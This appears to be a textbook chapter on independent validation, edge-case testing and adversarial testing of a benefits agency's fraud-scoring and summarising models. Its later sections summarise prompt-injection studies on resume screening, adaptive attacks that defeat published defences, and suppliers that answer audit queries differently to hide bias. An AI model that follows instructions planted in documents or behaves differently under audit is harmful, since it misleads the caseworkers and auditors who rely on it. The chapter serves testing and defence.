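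The quoted passages also need checking. When Xiao and Cai used a model to screen 618 records, some of its quotations did not match the source word for word. Software can search each file for the quoted words and send any quotation it can't find to a person for review.

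## Designing independent validation and edge-case tests

The reviewers' sample of 600 files describes what the agency did in one quarter. It can't show how the next version of the model will treat future claims. Someone has to test that version before it decides real claims, and a pass is more credible if the tester had nothing to gain from it.

### Who controls the test

A supplier can hire an outside firm to test its model and still control the result, so a reader of the test report should ask who did each part of the testing.

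| | Supplier in control | More independent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cases | The supplier picks claims it has already tried | The validator draws claims at random and adds her own |
| Holding the test data | The supplier has the cases and the answers | The validator keeps both and reports only the results |
| Paying | The supplier pays, and the last instalment depends on a pass | The agency or a regulator pays a fixed fee |
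| Publishing | The supplier can veto the report | The validator can publish after a set period for corrections |

Control of the test data matters even if nobody cheats. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of its model on the same 200 test claims and submits the best one. If every version has a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation is probably smaller.

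A supplier's veto over publication has a similar effect. If a system would fail half of all validations, a supplier that commissions three has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass, which it can publish while withholding any failures.

Few arrangements are independent in all four respects. METR's unpaid investigation at OpenAI, for example, relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

### What US bank regulators expect of validation

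US bank regulators have published guidance on validating models since at least 2000. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued the current text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026.

Its central idea is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. For example, a statistician at the benefits agency who noticed that the model counts a blank start date as 0 months in the job would have made an effective challenge only if someone then changed the default.

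The regulators divide validation into three parts. *Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design, including its assumptions, data and the developers' tests. A validator might ask whether frequent moves are a sign of fraud or only of renting. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as whether investigators found fraud in the claims that scored highest. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as conditions change, for example after the agency redesigns its claim form.

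SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The law firm Orrick compares the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The following changes matter most for validation.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
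|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure |
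| Technical detail | Long passages on back-testing, benchmarks and staff overrides | Mostly removed |

The change on independence is partly one of emphasis. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC already wanted banks to judge independence by "actions and outcomes", such as a record of models that changed after validation. They also let developers do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. But the new wording makes weak validation harder to spot from outside, because judging a review's rigour means reading it, which takes longer than checking an organisation chart.

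SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The benefits agency could borrow the three-part structure but would need to add to it. The software that checks document dates for R1 is rule-based, so it wouldn't count as a model. The Federal Reserve also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 1,400 honest claimants whose payments the agency held may have suffered badly at little cost to the agency.

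### Guidance for generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The regulators considered them too new and fast-changing to cover. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use such systems.

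On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that focuses on these systems. The title uses the US government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. It judges risk by what a system can do rather than by how sophisticated it is, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits the agency better than SR 26-2 does, because a simple date check can stop someone's income.

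Law firms' summaries give more detail on testing. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier keeps changing it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists adversarial tests and language models used as judges among the possible methods.

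The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. US state bank supervisors issued a separate framework for their own examiners in September. A bank still has to decide for itself how many cases to test and what error rate is acceptable.

### A sepsis model tested by its users

Epic Systems, a US hospital record software company, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often grade such models by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's first version, based on studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated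 Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The researchers identified the patients who had developed sepsis and looked at the scores the model had given them beforehand. The AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model caught only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, missing 67%, and 88% of the 6,971 stays it flagged were false alarms.

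The problem extended beyond Michigan. The 2026 *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering a total cohort of 922,754, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Differences beyond chance accounted for 99.7% of the variation between the results, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's own figures may have been accurate for its three sites, but other hospitals couldn't use them to predict their own results.

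Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while each hospital trains the second on its own data. Validating the second version at one hospital therefore tests a slightly different model from the one other hospitals use.

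The second version seems to rank patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 stays in four US health systems and reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It also reports that a low share of alerts were correct and that the alert burden was heavy, and it recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

A model with a high AUROC can easily produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the others, performance roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.88. It gives 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only 17% of its alerts are correct.

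Many studies evaluate a model only once per patient, for example on the highest score during the stay, even though the model keeps updating its prediction. If 12 false alerts about one patient interrupt a nurse, such a study counts them as one error.

### Building edge cases for R1 and the hold threshold

Records of past cases are good for measuring ordinary performance, but they may contain few *edge cases*, which are legitimate cases at or near a limit of the policy, the data or the system's intended use. A validator usually has to construct these. Suppose she is testing version 2.2 of the agency's model.

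1. She lists the limits. R1 allows income evidence up to 365 days old, and the hold threshold is 70.
2. She writes one ordinary claim and changes one detail at a time, so that each failure has an obvious cause. The claimant submits the form on 12 January 2026 and declares £1,200 a month.
3. She places a value on each limit and one step to either side.
4. She adds missing and contradictory information.
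5. The policy's owner writes down the required result for each case before anyone runs it.
6. She runs each case through the whole system, from the scanned payslip to the payment instruction, because the fault may lie outside the model.

In the threshold cases, the other inputs total 62 points, as on claim 15502, and each percentage point of income gap adds 0.4 points.

| Case | Required result |
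|---|---|
| Payslip dated 13 January 2025 (364 days old) | Accept payslip |
| Payslip dated 12 January 2025 (365 days) | Accept payslip |
| Payslip dated 11 January 2025 (366 days) | Reject payslip |
| Payslip with no date | Ask the claimant for a dated one |
| Payslip prints 12 January 2025, but the database has 11 January | Accept payslip, because version 4 of R1 uses the printed date |
| Payslip dated 12 January 2025, but the model scores the claim a day late | Accept payslip, because age runs to the day of submission |
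| Payslip dated 1 June 2027, form submitted 1 June 2028 | Reject payslip, because 2028 is a leap year and it is 366 days old |
| Employer reports £1,439 (score 69.97) | Pay |
| Employer reports £1,440 (score exactly 70) | Flag for a hold |
| Employer reports £1,441 (score 70.03) | Flag for a hold |

Each case tests for a mistake a programmer could easily make. If she wrote "less than 365" instead of "at most 365", the software would handle 364 and 366 days correctly and fail only at 365. If the software rounds scores before comparing them with the threshold, it will wrongly flag the claim at 69.97. The leap-year case would expose software that treats "365 days" as "the same date last year", a mistake that none of the 2026 dates would reveal.

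The payslip with no date shows that writing test cases can also expose gaps in a policy. R1 doesn't cover undated evidence, so the owner had to decide how the agency should handle it. Without that decision, the software might have used the upload date and treated a five-year-old payslip as new.

### Combining factors without testing everything

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. For example, the software may handle paper forms and undated documents correctly when they arrive separately, but stamp today's date on an undated document that arrives with a paper form.

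Suppose the validator wants to vary four factors with three levels each. Testing every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cases. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that every pair of levels from two different factors appear together in at least one case, which nine cases can achieve.

| Case | Income document | Form | Income from | Address changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In date | Online | Job | None |
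| 2 | In date | Paper | Self-employment | One |
| 3 | In date | Telephone | Pension | Three |
| 4 | Too old | Online | Self-employment | Three |
| 5 | Too old | Paper | Pension | None |
| 6 | Too old | Telephone | Job | One |
| 7 | No date | Online | Pension | One |
| 8 | No date | Paper | Job | Three |
| 9 | No date | Telephone | Self-employment | None |

The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, 54 in total. Each case covers six combinations, so nine cases cover all 54 exactly once. Fewer than nine cases would not be enough, because any two factors have nine combinations between them. The required result for R1 depends only on the first column, so the software has a fault if the form or the source of income changes that result.

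Case 8 would expose the fault triggered by combining undated documents with paper forms. But if the fault also required self-employment, all nine cases would miss it, since none combines those three levels. The set covers 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. Where a wrong decision would be especially harmful, the validator can add three-way cases or run all 81 possible cases. Running them all takes little effort for software that checks dates, but more if a person has to read a summary for each case.

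### Checking pairs of cases against each other

Nobody can look up the correct fraud score for a claimant, but a validator may still know how two scores should compare. Software testers call this method *metamorphic testing*. At the agency, she could require these relations:

- If only the claim number changes, the result stays the same.
- If the claim date and the document date both move forward 30 days, the R1 result stays the same.
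- If the gap between declared and reported income shrinks, the score doesn't rise.
- If the documents in the file change order, the language model's recommendation stays the same.

The test with only the nationality changed, which the reviewer used for R2, works the same way.

A broken relation proves that at least one of the two results is wrong, but not which one. Both results may be wrong even when the relation is intact. For example, a system that holds every claim satisfies all four relations. With a language model, the validator must also run some unchanged files twice. If the recommendation changes in 3% of those repeats, she can't attribute a 3% difference after reordering the documents to their order.

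The 2011 guidance describes *sensitivity analysis*, a related method that changes inputs slightly to see whether the output moves more than expected. The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended varying several inputs at once, to find unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values. Such a test, run before the agency used version 2.2, could have revealed the 18 points that the blank start date added to claim 15502.

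### Why random testing misses rare failures

Suppose one claim in 1,000 has a payslip exactly 365 days old, and the software wrongly rejects all of them. That affects about 40 of the agency's 40,000 claims each quarter. By the formula used for repeated replays, a random test of 300 claims has only a 26% chance of including one of them. The validator would need about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance, and even then she might overlook the few failures among thousands of correct results. The edge-case set can reveal the same fault with one claim because it deliberately includes a payslip that is exactly 365 days old.

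That advantage exists only for failures somebody thought of. A random test can also find a fault nobody expected, such as one that affects a single employer's payslips. If a language model invents a fact in about one in 1,000 summaries with no visible pattern, there is no boundary to test, and the validator does need thousands of runs. She should use both methods and rely more on random tests where she understands the system least.

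### Later claims and small groups

Developers often set aside part of their data for testing. If they train a model on some claims from 2024 and test it on others, both sets share the same forms, rules and economic conditions. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted banks to test forecasts against outcomes from a period that the developers had not used, and didn't accept set-aside data as a substitute. The 2026 guidance still mentions such testing, but only briefly. HMRC's rollout showed that a change in procedure can also make earlier results a poor guide.

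The 2011 guidance also recommended running the old and new models on the same later cases. If the new model doesn't do better, it needs more work. Before comparing the models at the benefits agency, the validator should have staff investigate a random sample of the paid claims that only the new model would flag. Staff rarely investigate these claims, so the comparison would otherwise favour the old model.

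An overall result can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 claimants use the Welsh-language form, and the model wrongly flags 20% of them but only 3% of everyone else. The overall rate is 3.17%, which looks almost normal. A random test of 2,000 claims would contain about 20 Welsh forms. If the model wrongly flagged 4 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. The validator could narrow that range to about 16% to 24% by drawing 200 Welsh forms separately.

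A reviewer should name the groups she will compare before she runs the tests. If she tests 20 groups that the model treats equally, at the usual 5% level and with independent results, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be treated worse by chance. A group she notices only afterwards is worth testing again on new cases.

### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Once the agency has announced a launch date, almost any result can seem acceptable. It should therefore write down its *acceptance criteria*, the results the system must achieve, before the validator runs any tests. Here is a possible set.

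| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Edge cases and pairwise cases | Every result as required |
| 500 pairs of claims, scoring model | No broken relations |
| 500 pairs of files, language model | Recommendation changes no more often than on unchanged files |
| Flagged claims from a later quarter | At least 30% fraudulent |
| Named groups | Share of honest claimants flagged at most 2 percentage points above the overall share |

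The first criterion allows no errors because comparing two dates is simple arithmetic, and one wrong answer means the software has a fault. For the fourth, someone has to decide beforehand whether the estimate itself or the lower end of its 95% range must reach 30%. If investigators check 500 flagged claims and find fraud in exactly 150, the estimate is 30%, but the true share could well be 27%. For the lower end of the range to reach 30%, they must find fraud in about 171 of the 500. Someone has to make the same choice beforehand for the margins in the other rows.

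The criteria should also set out what happens after a failure. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were resolved. The Federal Reserve now accepts that an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A benefits agency in that position could let the model prioritize cases for caseworkers but not stop payments.

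The supplier will know which cases the system failed, so it could fix only those. After the repair, the validator should rerun the old cases to check that nothing else broke, then add new ones with different dates and amounts that the supplier hasn't seen. If a criterion turns out to be unreasonable, the agency can change it, but it should publish the result under both versions.

### Are constructed cases too artificial?

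When a system fails an edge case, its supplier may object, sometimes correctly, that no real claimant would send such a file. A validator can easily invent a person who couldn't exist. A high failure rate on a set of difficult cases also doesn't predict the failure rate on ordinary claims.

Edge-case tests check whether a system follows a rule in a situation that the rule covers, not how often the system fails. If about 40 claimants a quarter have a payslip exactly 365 days old, the case is realistic enough to test, and even one legitimate claim that the software gets wrong disproves "we always apply R1 correctly".

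How realistic test cases need to be depends on the kind of system. Software that subtracts one date from another will give the same answer whether or not the rest of the file is realistic, but a language model processes the whole file, so an artificial one may change its behaviour. Artificial cases can make a system look worse than it is, or better, as in Karvonen and Marks's tests on job applications.

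For a language model, the validator should start from real files, replace the identifying details, and make one small change to each. She can then mix the altered files with unaltered ones and ask caseworkers to pick them out. If they can't do this reliably, the supplier has a weak case for calling the altered files unrealistic. She can also search past claims for real examples near each limit. If the system handles those correctly and fails only on the constructed versions, she should check her test for errors before blaming the system.

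## Testing against deliberate manipulation

The validator writes her edge cases beforehand and doesn't change them in response to the software's decisions. But a dishonest claimant whose claim is held can change a figure and try again. In an *adversarial test*, the tester imitates this claimant by trying to obtain a wrong decision, choosing each input after seeing how the system responded to earlier ones. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 is much more serious when people are trying to manipulate the system, because someone who finds it can use it every time.

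### Describing the opponent

Saying that a system was tested against attack means little unless the tester specifies who was attacking. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal, knowledge and capability of job applicants who hide text in their resumes. The applicants control everything in the file and know that employers use screening software, but they can't see how it works. A tester should also specify the number of attempts, the cost of each and what counts as success. Here are three possible opponents of the benefits agency.

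| | Claimant who adjusts her figures | Seller of false payslips | Claimant who writes to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The claimant | The seller and the customers | The claimant |
| What they can change | Declared income and job start date | Any document a customer submits | The text of her letters |
| What they know | The questions on the form and her own results | The results of every customer's claim | That software summarises her file |
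| Attempts | One a month | 50 a month | One per claim |
| Cost of each | Risk of prosecution | £20 and the same risk | Almost nothing |
| Success | The agency pays a claim it should have held | The agency accepts a false payslip | The summary omits a real discrepancy |

The seller is the most dangerous of the three, since a limit on claims per person barely affects someone with 50 customers.

### Changes a claimant could really make

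Suppose a claimant earns £1,500 a month, declares £1,200, and otherwise matches claimant 15502. Version 2.2 of the model scores her claim at 72 and flags it. She can't alter her employer's return, but if she declares £1,251, the gap falls just below 20%, the score falls just below 70 and the agency pays.

She can also fill in the blank start date to claim five years in her job, which removes 18 points. She could then declare as little as £910 and still score just below 70, hiding £590 a month instead of £249. A tester who changed only one value at a time would miss this. One possible remedy is to check start dates with employers.

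A test that ignored these limits might lower the employer's figure and report a failure that no claimant could cause. Testers can also make the opposite mistake by generating impossible records, discarding them and concluding that the system is safe. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts whether borrowers will default by making small changes to loan records until the prediction changed. Most of the altered records were impossible, for example because the monthly instalment no longer matched the loan amount, interest rate and term. After these were discarded, an average of 3.7 successful alterations remained.

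The second method recalculated the instalment after every change and altered only fields that a borrower can influence. It averaged 2,832.3 successes against the same model, with the same limit on the size of each change. The first method's figure of 3.7 mainly showed that it was bad at producing valid records.

An altered record can be valid even if an attacker could not have produced it. In a test on a set of online payments, there were 93.7 successes when altered records only had to be valid, but 4.3 when changes were limited to fields that a fraudster controls.

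Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction, including changes few borrowers would want, such as a good borrower whom the model now expects to default. Their limit on the size of changes also doesn't measure what those changes would cost in money. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its simulated attacks, which don't fully reflect borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. The agency's tester should therefore record what each successful change would cost a real claimant and which existing check might catch it.

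### Documents that address the model

A language model receives its instructions and the claimant's documents as text, and it may follow an instruction contained in a document. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The agency's model only writes summaries, but a summary that leaves out the income gap could lead a caseworker to refuse a justified hold.

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1%. In more than 90% of those cases, the text contained no instructions, only extra skills or experience that software would read but a recruiter wouldn't see. A test set of only hidden instructions would therefore miss the most common kind of manipulation.

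General-purpose detectors did badly on these resumes. Two found 7 and 5 of 100 known cases, while a third found 87 but also flagged most of the honest resumes. Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 cases from those that both of their own detectors had flagged, so the comparison can't show what their detectors miss. A more useful check compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. The agency could do this with payslips, since hidden text on a payslip would be suspicious whatever it said.

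The tester also has to define what counts as a successful attack. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares each altered resume with the original and counts a success only if the result improves or the model follows the inserted text. This avoids crediting the attack when the candidate would have passed anyway. With a language model, the tester should run both versions several times.

A manipulated document can also change the reasons given for a decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared the decisions and justifications of four language models that screened resumes. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, it also introduced a new problem into the justification, such as a false statement that the candidate met a requirement. Attacks also introduced new problems in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, and a tester who looked only at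 decisions would have missed all eight. At the agency, the caseworker relies on the summary, so the tester must check its content.

A defence can also be so strict that it blocks honest letters. A claimant might write, "Please ignore the March payslip, my employer has corrected it." That is an instruction, but also evidence the agency should consider. The test set should include honest letters like this one, and the agency should count how many the defence blocks.

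### Why fixed tests overstate a defence

One common defence is to mark a document as material to assess and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. Test results for this defence depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to get around it.

In Barach's test, this separation stopped every attack, whereas 16.7% succeeded against filters alone. But a simple program stood in for the screening model, so the test couldn't show whether a real model would maintain the separation. Roy and colleagues tested real models on 210 artificial resumes. Without protection, the models followed instructions embedded in resumes about 96% of the time, and the defences could cut this to below 6%. One model kept following the instructions even when the text was specially marked. The study used prepared attacks and did not test attackers who adapt.

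*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt their methods to the defence. Most of these defences had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In one type of test, a program proposed a text, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. Against a defence that marks which text the model should trust, attacks prepared in advance succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with more than 95% for adaptive attacks.

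The tests of marked text used AI agents doing office tasks, so the 95% figure can't be carried over to resumes or benefit claims. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how often it would fail in ordinary use. Even so, the 1% figure was a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do.

The tester should know how the defence works. Opponents may learn this from former staff, from a supplier's brochure or by trial and error. One of the 12 defences ran the model a second time on a harmless task and raised an alarm if the model took the same actions both times. Attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about the defence, and 95% when it had a full description. If the agency added a filter for hidden text and didn't tell the tester, she might spend the whole test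 hiding text and report that the system was safe.

Testing should involve human attackers as well as automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The competition had more than 500 participants, so a single tester should expect to find fewer successful attacks.

Ordinary code can be a stronger defence than a warning to the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a check in the surrounding software let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search an answer for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a misleading summary. The agency could instead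 use code to display the two income figures on the caseworker's screen, so that she sees the gap even if the summary is misleading.

The agency could organise its own adaptive test as follows.

1. Make an isolated copy of the whole system that can't pay anyone or send notices.
2. Choose invented claims that deserve a hold and that the system currently flags.
3. Give the tester a description of every defence, and fix the number of attempts.
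4. After each attempt, tell her only what the real opponent would learn, such as whether the agency paid. Then repeat the test with fuller feedback, to see what would happen if more information leaked.
5. Have someone else check that each successful change was feasible.
6. Keep the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, because nobody can calculate a success rate without them.

After a repair, as with edge cases, rerunning the old attacks isn't enough, and the tester needs to start searching again.

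### What repeated attempts do to a 2% risk

Suppose a false payslip has a 2% chance of getting past the agency's checks. By the formula used for repeated replays, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 = 0.636, or about 64%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |

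If a system blocks 98% of false payslips, a seller needs 50 attempts on average to get one accepted. At £20 per attempt, each success costs the seller about £1,000, plus the risk of prosecution. The business may be worthwhile if an accepted payslip brings in more than that. A report that gives only the 98% figure would omit these costs and returns.

The calculation is wrong if the attempts aren't independent. Software that only compares dates gives the same answer every time, so sending it the same payslip 50 times amounts to one attempt. The 2% might also mean that one payslip design in 50 always works and the others never do, in which case a seller who finds the working design will succeed every time. Attempts also stop being independent if the agency investigates everyone whose payslip came from the same source.

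Opponents who learn do better than the formula predicts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while trying to make a model take an unrelated action, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. The most robust of the seven models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios, but all 320 in only 66. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula would predict about 74 scenarios without a success after 320 attempts. The lower figure fits with the agents learning, though with 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

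The result also depended on which model ran the attack. When weaker Gemini models ran it, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A tester using one of those weaker models could have reported a perfect score. The researchers, who work for Google, had switched off the safeguards outside its models, so the complete products may resist attacks better.

Opponents can also reduce each other's advantage. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had models rank ten equally qualified candidates. With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding one sentence of praise to a single resume moved it up about four places on average. The advantage almost disappeared once about eight of the ten used the sentence, since they couldn't all come first. The benefits agency can't count on this effect because it compares each score with a fixed threshold,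 so one claimant's success doesn't make the next one's less likely.

### When the tested system differs from the live one

The organisation under review may manipulate the test. It could supply data with few difficult cases, submit a different model, or recognise the auditor's questions and answer them differently. A system may also behave differently during a test without any dishonesty, for example because the test copy has an older table of default values or because caseworkers take more care when they know someone is watching.

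*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that receives all of an auditor's questions at once and can change its answers before replying. The auditor can detect such changes only if she already has some idea of what honest answers look like.

A dishonest supplier may need to change only a few answers to hide bias. In the earlier test for nationality bias, 400 pairs of files produced 800 answers. The recommendation differed in 20 pairs, and the foreign version did worse in 16 of them. If the supplier altered four answers so that four of those 16 pairs matched, the split would be 12 to 4. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7.7% of the time, which is above the auditor's 5% threshold, so she would no longer reject the presumption that nationality makes no difference.

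*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) suggests that the auditor include some questions whose answers she already has from elsewhere, such as the supplier's public service. If the supplier can't tell which questions these are, including 80 of them among the 800 would give her about a 34% chance of catching at least one of the four altered answers, and including 400 would raise that to about 94%. The method works much better against a supplier that has to alter many answers.

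Some manipulation happens before the test begins. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor who only queries the model can't detect that a developer edited its parameters by hand, but one who also has the training data and code can. To detect that the developer trained many models and submitted the one that looked best, the auditor also needs a model-selection plan that the developer registered in advance.

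The auditor can look for most of these differences by comparing the test with live decisions.

| Possible difference | Check |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Compare the share of paper forms, blank start dates and holds in the test data with the full list of claims |
| A different model | Pick live claims at random, run their stored inputs through the tested copy and compare the scores with those recorded at the time |
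| Special treatment of tests | Send invented claims through the ordinary claim form and compare the results with those for the same claims in the test |
| A change after the test | Repeat the comparison of live scores every month |

A few people at the agency must know which claims are invented so that they can stop any payments. The staff and the supplier who handle the claims must not know. If the agency also supplies the recorded scores, the auditor should match the resulting holds against the bank's list, which the agency doesn't control.

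Even if all 300 scores match, the tested copy could still differ from the live model on up to about 1% of claims, the same limit as for the clean sample of 300 holds. For a language model, the auditor should first measure how often the tested copy gives different scores when run repeatedly on the same claim.

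## Reporting test results and interpreting them

Suppose the validator has finished testing version 2.3 of the agency's model. The managers who decide whether to use it will probably read one page, and the supplier would like that page to report a 98% pass rate. The managers can't tell what the 98% means without details that a one-page summary usually leaves out.

### What a validation report must state

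| Item | What the report states | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Model, threshold, default values and any instructions to a language model | Whether the agency now runs the system that the validator tested |
| Access | Whether the validator could only run cases or could also read code and documents | Which faults she had a chance of finding |
| Case selection | Who chose the cases, from which list and how | Which claimants the result describes, and whether the supplier could have practised |
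| Exclusions and denominator | How many cases she drew, ran and scored, with a reason for each gap | Whether dropping cases changed the result |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a pass, including blank answers and rule-breaking | Whether another reasonable rule would give a different result |
| Reference answers | Who set them, when, and how often reviewers disagreed | Whether the "wrong" answers were really wrong |
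| Subgroups and conditions | Counts for each named group and type of case | Whether a good average hides a bad result |
| Intervals | The range around each figure and the method behind it | Whether the result could be chance |
| Attempts | How many versions, reruns and attacks people tried | Whether someone picked the best of many results |
| Failures | Input, output and required result for every failed case | Whether the failures share a cause |
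| Interests | Who paid, and who could edit or block the report | Who stood to gain from a pass |

Leaving unfinished investigations out of a test result can turn a failure into a pass. One of the agency's acceptance criteria requires at least 30% of flagged claims from a later quarter to be fraudulent. Suppose the validator draws 500 flagged claims, and investigators find fraud in 140 but can't finish investigating 60 of the others. Excluding those 60 gives 140 / 440, or 31.8%, which passes. But the share of all 500 could be anywhere from 28%, which fails, if none of the 60 are fraudulent, to 40% if all of them are. Readers who see only "31.8%" can't tell that the result depends on the 60 unfinished cases.

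The report needs to include every failure in full because a few selected examples can mislead readers about whether the errors share a cause. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the complete list takes only a few pages, and the validator can remove names and addresses before including it.

### What the NIST drafts cover

NIST, the US standards agency, published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026. Both are voluntary.

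*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. The draft (AI 300-1) includes a default profile for models that marks each piece of information as required, recommended or optional. Several of the profile's fields overlap with a validation report.

| Information about the model | Status in the default profile |
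|---|---|
| Enough detail to identify the model | Required |
| Version identifier | Recommended if outsiders can use the model |
| Evaluation methods, test data and results | Recommended |
| Weaknesses that testing revealed | Recommended if users might not expect them |
| Evaluations by third parties, and their access | Optional |
| Results broken down into parts | Optional |
| Confidence intervals | Optional |

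A document can conform to the profile even if its recommended fields are empty, so a developer could claim conformity without publishing a single test result. The evaluation fields also don't specifically cover excluded cases or a full list of failures. These gaps are partly deliberate, because Amironesei and Dunietz wanted templates that suit almost any organisation, and they expect internal documents to be more thorough than public ones. They also let anyone write a stricter profile, so the benefits agency could write one that makes all 11 items in the first table compulsory and include it in its supplier contracts.

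The draft's narrow definition of a model is a bigger problem for the agency. It includes the model's structure and parameters but leaves out the software around them. The default that turned a blank start date into 0 months and the cut-off that kept page 14 of the claimant's file from the language model would probably fall outside it. NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature and leaves it to future work. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, disagrees. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argues that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact, and that researchers have already produced several frameworks for documenting systems.

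The other draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, using a set of tests called "events". The agency could treat its edge cases, later claims and simulated attacks as three events. Because each organisation designs its own assessment, two organisations could follow the framework and still produce results that are not comparable. According to Zhao and colleagues, the draft also warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". The agency's fraud figures have this weakness, since they count only the fraud that investigators found.

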